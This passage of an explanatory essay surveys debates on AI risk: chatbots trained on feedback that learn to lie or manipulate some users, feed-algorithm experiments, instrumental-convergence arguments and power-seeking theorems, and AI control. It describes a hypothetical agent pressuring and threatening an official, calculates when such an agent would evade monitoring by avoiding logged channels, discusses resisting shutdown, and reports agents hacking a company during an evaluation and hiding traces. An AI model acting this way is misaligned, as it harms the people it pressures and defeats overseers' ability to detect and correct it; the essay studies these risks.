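Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. When the researchers filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking chatbot stopped lying but began to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found little wrong with the chatbots, and no difference between the 2% version and the original model.

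All four studies show that training can find and use a way to influence people if the simulation contains one. They can't show how often real people can be influenced in such ways, because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users respond. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up that would reward manipulation, and Krueger and colleagues say the shifts in their news simulation follow from its design. The result from Williams and colleagues depends least on realistic users, since it needs only a few people who reward bad advice, and such people plausibly exist.

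### Experiments on real feeds

For several years, the best evidence from real users suggested that feed algorithms had little political effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

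That experiment switched an algorithm off for people who had already been using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching one on as well as off, on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 active US users to stay on either the chronological feed or X's algorithmic feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the other 1,206 the chronological one.

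Compared with staying on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Their party identification and affective polarisation (how much warmer they felt towards their own party than towards the other) didn't change.

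Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, which matches the Meta result. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because users who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would stay in their feeds if they later switched back. To check this, the researchers looked at each person's chronological feed at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher among people who had switched the algorithm on than among those who had never left the chronological feed.

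The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and they had actively changed X's default setting. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, but they acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control might affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to its content. For most participants, the study also relied on self-reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed.

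A different experiment on X gives stronger evidence that the order of posts can affect how people feel. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, studied 1,256 users for 10 days during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then moved those posts up or down the feed without removing any. According to a summary by Northeastern University, people who saw less of this material became about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became about 2 points cooler. X's own algorithm had no such effect in the 2023 experiment, perhaps because it didn't single out hostile posts in this way.

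These changes are small for any one person, but they came from days or weeks of exposure, and a platform can apply a ranking to all its users. Averages might also hide larger effects on a few people. If a feed moved 2% of its users by one standard deviation and no one else, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. In the 2023 experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the combined index ran from 0.04 to 0.21, so an effect of that size could easily have gone undetected. The selective behavior that Williams and colleagues produced in chatbots would therefore be very hard to detect in such a field experiment.

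None of the experiments shows that a recommender changed people because doing so raised its score. In the 2024 study, researchers chose the ranking. In the 2023 study, the conservative shift might have been a by-product of promoting popular posts, since posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. It might also reflect choices by the platform's owner. Finding user tampering in the strict sense would require comparing a live system with one whose training ignored how recommendations change people. A platform could do this by training one version on the next click and another on the long run, giving them to random groups of users, and measuring how far each group's tastes moved. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't control the training.

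### Juries and addictive design

Lawyers for young users make the simpler claim that platforms keep people using them to the point of harm. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury agreed in the case of a 20-year-old woman who said that addiction to social media had damaged her mental health. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and each company's negligence a substantial factor in causing harm. The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70% of it, according to Good Morning America. Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the suit accused the companies of failing to warn of the risks, and that the jurors added punitive damages of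 $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. According to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, the jury found that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms, in a case that also involved allegations of child sexual exploitation. The verdict therefore mainly concerns what the company told people and provides little evidence about what a ranking algorithm does to them.

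The Los Angeles verdict is closer to the subject, but it doesn't confirm Russell's argument either. International Business Times UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial* lists autoplay and continuous scrolling among the design features at issue. Both can keep someone on an app whatever it shows her, without a system that has learned to alter her tastes. The jury was also deciding one woman's case, whereas the field experiments estimate averages. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) presents the nine days of deliberation as a sign of how hard it is to determine how much of a young person's distress is due to social media. Google, which owns YouTube, said the case misunderstood YouTube, which it called a streaming platform and "not a social media site."

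The verdict does matter for blame, because the jury held companies responsible for products they had designed, without having to decide whether anyone had set out to hurt the plaintiff or whether an algorithm had aims of its own. Thousands of similar claims are pending and can proceed on the same basis, without relying on a ban on manipulative AI such as the European Union's.

### One kind of action, on one platform

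A recommender adapts to the person using it, which the tracking tools in Oregon and Minneapolis did not do. But it can only choose posts, change their order, and perhaps decide when to send a notification. Unlike the agent seeking the warehouse permit, it can't write to Mara or complain to her supervisor, and it can't argue with her as a chatbot can.

The recommender also works only where she uses it, so it can't show her anything if she deletes the app, although the company may still hold her data and an advertising system may still identify her phone. Escaping a feed is easier than escaping an ex-partner, even if the Los Angeles case suggests that some people find it very hard to stop using one.

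The largest difference is that a recommender's objective adds up responses from all users rather than referring to Mara in particular. The man looking for her would not accept somebody else in her place, but another user who clicks as often would add just as much to the recommender's total. If the company scores the system on how accurately it predicts clicks, as Krueger and colleagues did in their news simulation, and Mara's clicks are hard to predict, the score may even improve when she leaves.

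## The view that general agents could turn against people unasked

Unlike a recommender's score, the permit agent's success depends on Mara in particular, and it went after her although nobody had told it to. People who hold this view expect agents to do such things more often and more skilfully as they improve, and they worry that nobody will be able to stop the most capable ones. Their argument has five premises:

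1. Companies will build general agents that are very capable and plan ahead, because such agents are useful.
2. Some of these agents will have objectives that differ from what their makers want, either because the makers specified the objective badly or because training taught the agent something else.
3. Whatever the objective, it nearly always helps to have access and resources, and to keep others from interfering.
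4. A person who can refuse the agent something, or switch it off, is therefore an obstacle.
5. People may not correct a capable agent in time.

Access, resources and continued operation are instrumental goals, meaning that an agent may want them only because they help it do something else. The first four premises are enough for an agent to send Mara a threatening message. If the fifth also holds, the result is a loss of control rather than a fault that someone catches.

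On this view, an agent could turn against people without hating them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic proponent of the argument, wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." The philosopher Gallow quotes this line in *Instrumental Divergence* before criticising the argument. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives a gentler example, in which one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy them both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they are in conflict.

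The second premise is the easiest to illustrate. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts the argument as a whole but describes several small cases. One agent was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, had come to value the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. These systems were simple and harmed nobody. The third premise is needed to explain why a slightly wrong objective would set an agent against people.

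### From a chess robot to Carlsmith's premises

That premise goes back to Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." In a talk the next year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play while it is off, so it will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, even if nobody programmed a survival instinct into it. More computers would help it play, so it will try to break into them, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

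Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) splits the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will still tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

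Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people file a tax return without having a drive to do so. An agent that places no value on its own existence may still have a reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown could keep its goal from being achieved. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to protect a particular copy if something else will continue pursuing the goal. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it valued. But Bostrom also noted that acquiring resources may often not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it, and this is probably true of most agents today.

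In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom saw the outlines of an argument that the default result of creating a machine far more intelligent than people would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this into six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them.
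2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause something like a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until AI systems have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
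6. This is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the total is the product of six probabilities. If each were 60%, an invented figure, the total would be about 5%. At 70% each, it would be about 12%. Fairly small changes in these probabilities can therefore double the total, and Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable." He updated it ten months before GPT-4 was released, so it doesn't account for the agents that METR now tests.

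His explanation of why correction might fail is more useful than the number. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread, an agent with a bad objective could respond to the people containing it, as the permit agent did when it turned to Mara's supervisor. The concern has spread well beyond philosophers, and Thorstad lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the AI pioneers who share it.

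### When it pays to pressure a reviewer

A toy calculation shows how premises 3 and 4 work. Suppose the permit agent chooses whichever action has the highest expected score, and that a permit counts as 1 and no permit as 0. If the agent accepts Mara's refusal, it has a 10% chance of getting the permit some other way. If it pressures her, the chance rises to 30%, but its objective charges it an amount c for pressuring people. The expected scores are:

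accept the refusal: 0.1

pressure the reviewer: 0.3 − c

The agent pressures Mara if 0.3 − c is greater than 0.1, that is, if c is less than 0.2. It can therefore care about her somewhat and still pressure her. An agent with a charge of 0.19 has nearly the same objective as one with a charge of 0.21 and would behave identically in most tests, but only the first would threaten her.

The penalty needed to protect Mara also rises with the value of the permit. If the objective gives the permit for a much larger development a value of 10, pressuring her adds 2 to the expected score instead of 0.2. A penalty of 0.5 would protect her in the warehouse case but not in the larger one.

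Supervision can restrain an agent that has no scruples, but only up to a point. Suppose c is zero, but there is a probability q that someone notices the pressure, shuts the agent down and withdraws the application. Pressure now succeeds with probability 0.3 × (1 − q), so it is better than leaving Mara alone only if q is below two thirds. At 70%, the agent leaves her alone, since 0.09 is less than 0.1. But if telephoning her instead of using the company's logged email cuts q to 50%, the probability of success rises to 0.15 and pressure is again the better option. An agent that behaves well only because somebody is watching has an instrumental reason to avoid being seen, which makes the fifth premise more plausible.

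In a trained model, any reluctance the agent has comes from its training, not from a line of code that sets c. Engineers have to estimate it mostly from how the agent behaves.

### A theorem about being switched off

The calculation assumes that we know the agent's goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what we can say about an agent whose goal we don't know.

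Suppose someone is about to switch an agent off. The agent can allow this and end up off, or stay on and reach any one of three other outcomes. If only the final outcome counts, and the four outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in some order, there are 24 possible orders. Being off is worth the most in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. If the agent could reach 99 outcomes by staying on, staying on would be best in 99% of the orders.

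The proof starts with any reward function (a rule that gives each outcome points) under which being off is the best outcome. Swapping the points for being off with the points for A makes staying on the best choice. Swapping them with B's or C's does the same, so each reward function that favours being off has three counterparts that favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, on average, across many possible reward functions:

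POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get from state s, and γ is again the discount factor. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't affect. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front converts a total into an amount per step. If each outcome's points are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can choose among A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

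The same reasoning applies to larger settings, such as the video game Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost ends the game, whereas a player who stays alive can reach thousands of different outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most are unrelated to the game's real scoring. This is a good answer to critics who think that worries about power-seeking merely project human instincts onto machines, because the proof does not depend on the agent having instincts.

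But "most" here means most of the ways of shuffling points among outcomes, with each counted equally, and engineers don't choose objectives by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In their main example, if the rewards are random, an agent that counts only the next step has no tendency towards the side with more options.

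Gaining power is not always the best move. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first move is best for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

The theorem by Turner and colleagues concerns ideal agents in a finite world that the agents can observe completely. The researchers say it doesn't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power will take it from others. The small decision tree doesn't include Mara. It gives the agent a reason to stay on, but whether that reason leads to threats depends on who controls the switch and what else the agent could do to avoid being switched off.

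### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to acquire resources first, since that would delay the milk.

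He tests the idea with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws her desires at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably choose. In a one-off decision between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, or a series of decisions, he finds three biases: towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her current desires, and towards options that give her more choices later. In his example with three options, Sia has about a 38% chance of choosing the one that leaves the least to chance and a 29% chance of choosing the one that leaves the most. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources.

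This conflicts less with Turner's theorem than it seems. Turner and Gallow both find a tendency to keep options open, but Gallow denies that this amounts to a tendency to survive or to gain power in the ordinary sense. He also lets Sia care about how she reaches an outcome, not only the outcome itself. An agent that dislikes threatening people might then refuse to do it even if a threat would get the permit.

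The toy example supports part of his objection, because whether the agent treats her as an obstacle to remove depends on its alternatives. If ordering the missing drainage survey gives it a 60% chance of getting the permit, it will leave her alone even if its objective has no penalty for pressuring her. But if the survey can't arrive by the end of the month, and ordering it gives only a 5% chance of success before the deadline, pressuring her is again its best option.

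One could reply to Gallow that companies train agents to complete tasks rather than drawing their desires at random, and that people can block most tasks. Even the milk agent fails if someone switches it off on the way to the shop. Gallow accepts that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to desire to do that task, but he sets the point aside because he is testing Bostrom's argument on its own terms. An agent's aims may be much less alien than random desires would suggest, but the case against Mara's agent requires only an ordinary desire to get a permit.

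Gallow's finding on keeping one's desires also has critics. The finding matters because an agent that protects its goals would resist retraining. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because giving up a goal isn't a failure to pursue a goal the agent has. Bostrom's reasoning suggests the reply that the agent chooses while it still has the goal, and can foresee that it would do less for the goal after the change.

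Thorstad separates three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for existential catastrophe requires the third claim, and evidence for the first is not nearly enough to establish it. Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that a machine that valued green tea slightly too much would be technically misaligned but wouldn't endanger anyone.

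The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without destroying all its rivals, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They think it is still an open question exactly how strong the convergence argument is.

These are good reasons to doubt that catastrophe is the default outcome, but they offer Mara less reassurance. Plenty of fairly decent people who wouldn't rob a bank have pressured an official to get a form signed, and an agent could do the same to thousands of officials at once. Whether or not the agent would harm humanity, Mara is safe only if it values her interests more than what it would gain by pressuring her.

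### Ideal optimisers and trained models

The theorem is about agents that always find the best possible action, and no trained model does that outside very simple environments. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that extends the result to agents that fall slightly short of the best. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, covers decision-making that ranges from perfect to random. They argue that the result depends on whether changing some setting, such as the goal, redirects the agent to different outcomes. If more outcomes require staying on, more settings will lead the agent to stay on, even if it often makes mistakes. In the small tree, an agent that picked one of the four final outcomes at random would stay on three times out of four.

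Even so, Turner has become one of the sharper critics of the ideas behind his own theorem. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that giving an AI an objective to maximise seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for making it safe. That doubt was mainly about how to build good agents. His 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* is much broader, and describes the field of AI alignment as partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas." It criticises counting arguments, which count how many possible goals would lead to bad behavior and infer from that what training will probably produce.

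Reward is also only a number used to adjust a model during training, and the finished model may not be aiming at it. An agent that earned reward for getting permits might end up with the goal of getting permits, or it might just acquire a habit of filling in forms carefully and answering questions politely. The theorem applies to the first agent but has little bearing on the second, which may never compare what would happen if it threatened Mara with what would happen if it didn't.

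Omohundro argued that advanced systems would come to resemble ideal optimisers. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste its resources travelling in circles, and a clever rival could exploit it. A system able to modify itself would therefore remove such inconsistencies. Bostrom was less convinced, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of resolving them.

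Commercial pressure is probably a better reason to expect the gap to narrow. A company that wants an agent to finish a week's work has to train it to notice obstacles and find ways around them, so the agent must learn to choose actions for their results. An agent that has only learned the habit of filling in forms will get stuck when a permit is unexpectedly refused. If long tasks require agents that choose actions for their results, the argument will apply to them better as they improve, although they may also learn much more about which workarounds people consider acceptable.

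Thorstad puts a lot of weight on that last possibility. Russell had imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Because language models learn from human writing, they are much less likely than a simple game-playing agent to follow an instruction literally in a way that defeats its purpose.

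Russell's literal-minded machine is therefore a poor model of today's agents, but a single answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task. The orthogonality thesis also allows for a machine that fully understands morality and isn't motivated by it. The permit agent could probably explain why it is wrong to threaten a woman who has fled a frightening man. To refrain from threatening her, it would also have to give that reason more weight than getting the permit, even with the deadline approaching and the hold still in place.

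## The view that advanced algorithms will remain manageable technology

If the permit agent couldn't send Mara a message until somebody at the company had read it, how the agent weighs her interests would matter much less. People who expect AI to remain manageable put most of their hope in limits like this, which work whatever the agent's goals are.

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They see AI as a tool rather than something like a separate species, and they think people can and should keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their term "normal" covers technologies as important as electricity. They see serious dangers, including mass surveillance, but expect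 these to come mostly from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. ICE's use of ELITE fits that description much better than the permit agent does.

### Intelligence and power

The permit agent can't approve its own permit, however clever it is. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. The permit agent's limits include Mara's right to refuse, the accounts the company has given it, and the law against threatening officials.

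*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, makes a similar point about people. It argues that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, while defining it as skill with abstract ideas would lead us to expect physicists to run the world. The essay attributes power mainly to the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate. Donald Trump has power because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, whereas Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty.

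This is a good objection to any argument that moves directly from "smarter than us" to "more powerful than us." It offers less reassurance about an agent that already works inside an institution. The permit agent wrote to Mara in a company's name, then tried to use her supervisor's authority against her, and neither step took exceptional intelligence. In a reply to the essay, one reader adds that an AI system can copy itself and share what it learns, so it doesn't need to win people's trust to have collaborators.

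An agent can also acquire access through the people and software it deals with. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a long blog essay from the days of GPT-3, develops this reply while conceding much to the sceptics. It rules out three routes to catastrophe that earlier writers had imagined: self-replicating nanotechnology, an AI that rapidly redesigns itself, and an AI that can talk anyone into anything. The system it imagines is no better at manipulating people than the most skilled human con artist, and any weapons it designed would look familiar to today's engineers. Its only advantages are speed, a perfect memory that begins with all public data, and the ability to make plans too complex for people. The essay suggests picturing a system that can do any mental task a living person can, but 100 times as fast, so that it would finish a 40-hour working week in 24 minutes.

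Such a system would start by sending requests over the internet, most likely "hacking, bribing, and impersonating," and would later need a way to give people orders. The essay agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that power depends on circumstances, since the same system could do very little in the Amazon jungle or 17th-century London. But today it could rent computers fairly anonymously, and it could pass for a person because so many people interact through screens.

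*Set Sail For Fail?* examines how much harm an advanced system could do if safety research had failed and the system's goal were to make the Earth uninhabitable. It also assumes that the system understands the world vastly better than people do, at least in areas that matter when competing for resources. It doesn't try to show that any of this is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the essay quotes, similarly expects only "better and better gadgets," because a strategy is intelligent only in relation to a goal and an environment. The essay's counterargument is that a system could still outperform people at many goals in one particular environment, the Earth in this century.

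Mara's safety doesn't depend on who is right about superintelligence. The man's agent needed only an email account and a plausible story to approach her former colleague, and many human con artists have deceived people with less.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time to correct mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. Researchers develop a method, then companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, the method is a large language model, the product is an AI code editor, and early adopters use it to make simple apps. Each stage has its own delays, and the last can be very long. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

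They warn in their guide against confusing access to AI with its use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are now old, and barriers to use can fall quickly. Use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically.

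Faster AI may not speed up the world much. Suppose a warehouse permit takes 10 days of paperwork and 30 days of waiting for surveyors and officials. An agent that does the paperwork 100 times as fast cuts the total from 40 days to 30.1. Doing it 1,000 times as fast would save only about two more hours. This example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks, but because people cause nearly all the remaining delay, an agent with a deadline might start to pressure them.

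*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that adoption will be slow and that progress has speed limits. Members of the project also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. For Mara, though, the average speed of adoption is the wrong thing to measure. Hospitals may take twenty years to trust AI with a diagnosis, but a man with a grudge can subscribe to an agent today without an institution's approval.

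Slow adoption also doesn't protect against harm that happens before a product's release. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The following summer, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

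### Controlling an agent whose values may be wrong

AI researchers distinguish alignment, which means giving a system the right goals or values, from control, which means restricting and monitoring it so that it does little harm even if its values are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard."

The calculation about the permit agent shows how this could work, because an agent with no scruples left Mara alone once its chance of being caught rose above two thirds. The company could go further by letting the agent write only to the planning department's general address, blocking searches about individual officials, and having an employee read every message before it is sent. It could also divide the job among several narrow systems, as Eric Drexler has proposed for AI more generally. These measures don't require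 a scientific breakthrough, but they make the agent less useful. A company that buys an agent to save its staff time on emails will be tempted to drop the employee review.

After the incidents of 2026, many security specialists blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between them. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling AI agents remains an unsolved problem and will stay feasible only with enough investment. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up, which is less confident than "not particularly hard," but they still think an extra dollar would do more good in control than in alignment.

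The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) is more confident, attributing the incidents largely to flaws in oversight and engineering that known practices can reduce, such as isolating agents during tests and monitoring them continuously. That may explain what went wrong, but it doesn't show that the same practices will contain a more capable agent. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers with a background in environmental debates say they see little evidence of agents acting of their own volition. But the argument about instrumental goals requires only that a threat be useful to an agent's plan, whether or not the agent has volition.

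Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, draws nearly the opposite lesson. According to Wiblin's summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the Hugging Face attack developed almost as an attempted AI takeover would, and mainly lacked the aim of taking over completely and the step of treating humans as obstacles. Christiano thinks that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be about 50%. If the first four premises of the argument about instrumental goals are true, agents will sometimes treat a person as an obstacle. Whether they do so in practice matters more to this dispute than whether somebody at OpenAI was careless.

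Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the agents hid their traces badly and provoked a fierce public reaction while still far from causing serious harm. They see this as support for their view that AI's dangers will develop gradually enough for people to notice and respond. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the public hears only about agents that somebody caught. If another agent hid its traces well, its absence from the record would look like good news. Still, the known failures have given companies and lawmakers a warning while doing fairly little harm.

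That warning will only help if companies act on it. Even a cheap, well-understood and perfectly effective control method won't help Mara if nobody switches it on. Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

### The danger of preparing for a machine enemy

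Governments that expect a hostile superintelligence may try to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor think this could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology, because it concentrates power in the organisations most able to misuse it. ICE can already search health records, licence plate readings and phone locations. A government that also decided who could run the best AI models would have a further advantage over the people it tracks.

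*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) also argues that nonproliferation, or stopping a technology from spreading, is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one company's model leaks, the whole defence may fail. The paper favours resilience, which distributes defences across society. For Mara, this might mean strict limits on who can search plate records, and planning staff who know what to do when someone threatens an officer. Both would help whether the threat came from the man, a government employee or a piece of software.

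But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that preventing the concentration of power often means making powerful AI more widely available, and this could help the man find Mara. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse his request or close his account, but it can't do either if he has downloaded the model. Wider access may therefore protect her from a government with too much power while exposing her to a vindictive individual, and it isn't obvious which is the greater danger to her.

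Resilience also takes money and competent government. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it, and warn that without it governments may have to resort to extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. *Set Sail For Fail?* reaches a similar view of resilience, although it takes the threat of a hostile AI seriously. It suggests that making the world able to contain such an AI might be easier than alignment, and that alignment without resilience could leave too much power with whoever controls the AI.

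### Doubts about language models themselves

Some sceptics doubt that today's methods can produce very capable agents. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, because predicting text doesn't give a system a good enough model of the physical world to reason and plan with. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, stresses that these models are unreliable, especially in situations unlike their training examples.

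METR's 2026 results show that language models can carry out long tasks, which rules out the strongest version of these doubts. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better, since time horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate and models still do worse at work that a program can't check. LeCun's claim about human-level intelligence is harder to test with software tasks, which require little knowledge of the physical world.

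Unreliable agents can still be dangerous. Suppose the man's agent has only a 20% chance of finding Mara on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of finding her within ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In practice, the chance would be lower, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. But an unreliable agent might also mistake another woman for Mara and send the man to that woman's door.

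Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so their view doesn't depend on these doubts. They found it strange that many readers came to agree with them after being disappointed by GPT-5. They think neither a weak new model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's mind much about their view.

### What would change the sceptics' minds

It is therefore hard to say what evidence would count against their view. They describe their thesis as "almost tautological" to people who share their assumptions. When the *AI 2027* group asks them to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, they reply that such detailed scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. They may be right not to guess, but this leaves fewer predictions to test.

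Narayanan and Kapoor say they would be more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then build still better ones. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. An August 2026 essay in *At a glance*, a list of their essays, reports early evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. However, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. The two findings are compatible because short tasks are much easier than open-ended research, but the trend doesn't favour the sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect outside bottlenecks to prevent self-improvement from leading to superintelligence, though they say that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

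Kapoor and Narayanan say they underestimated how uneven AI progress would be, and so how quickly it could advance in a field like hacking. They now think agents might soon make cyberattacks widespread, and they call for urgent action. Narayanan also told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people are researching them. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and his co-authors from both camps agree that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems on its own.

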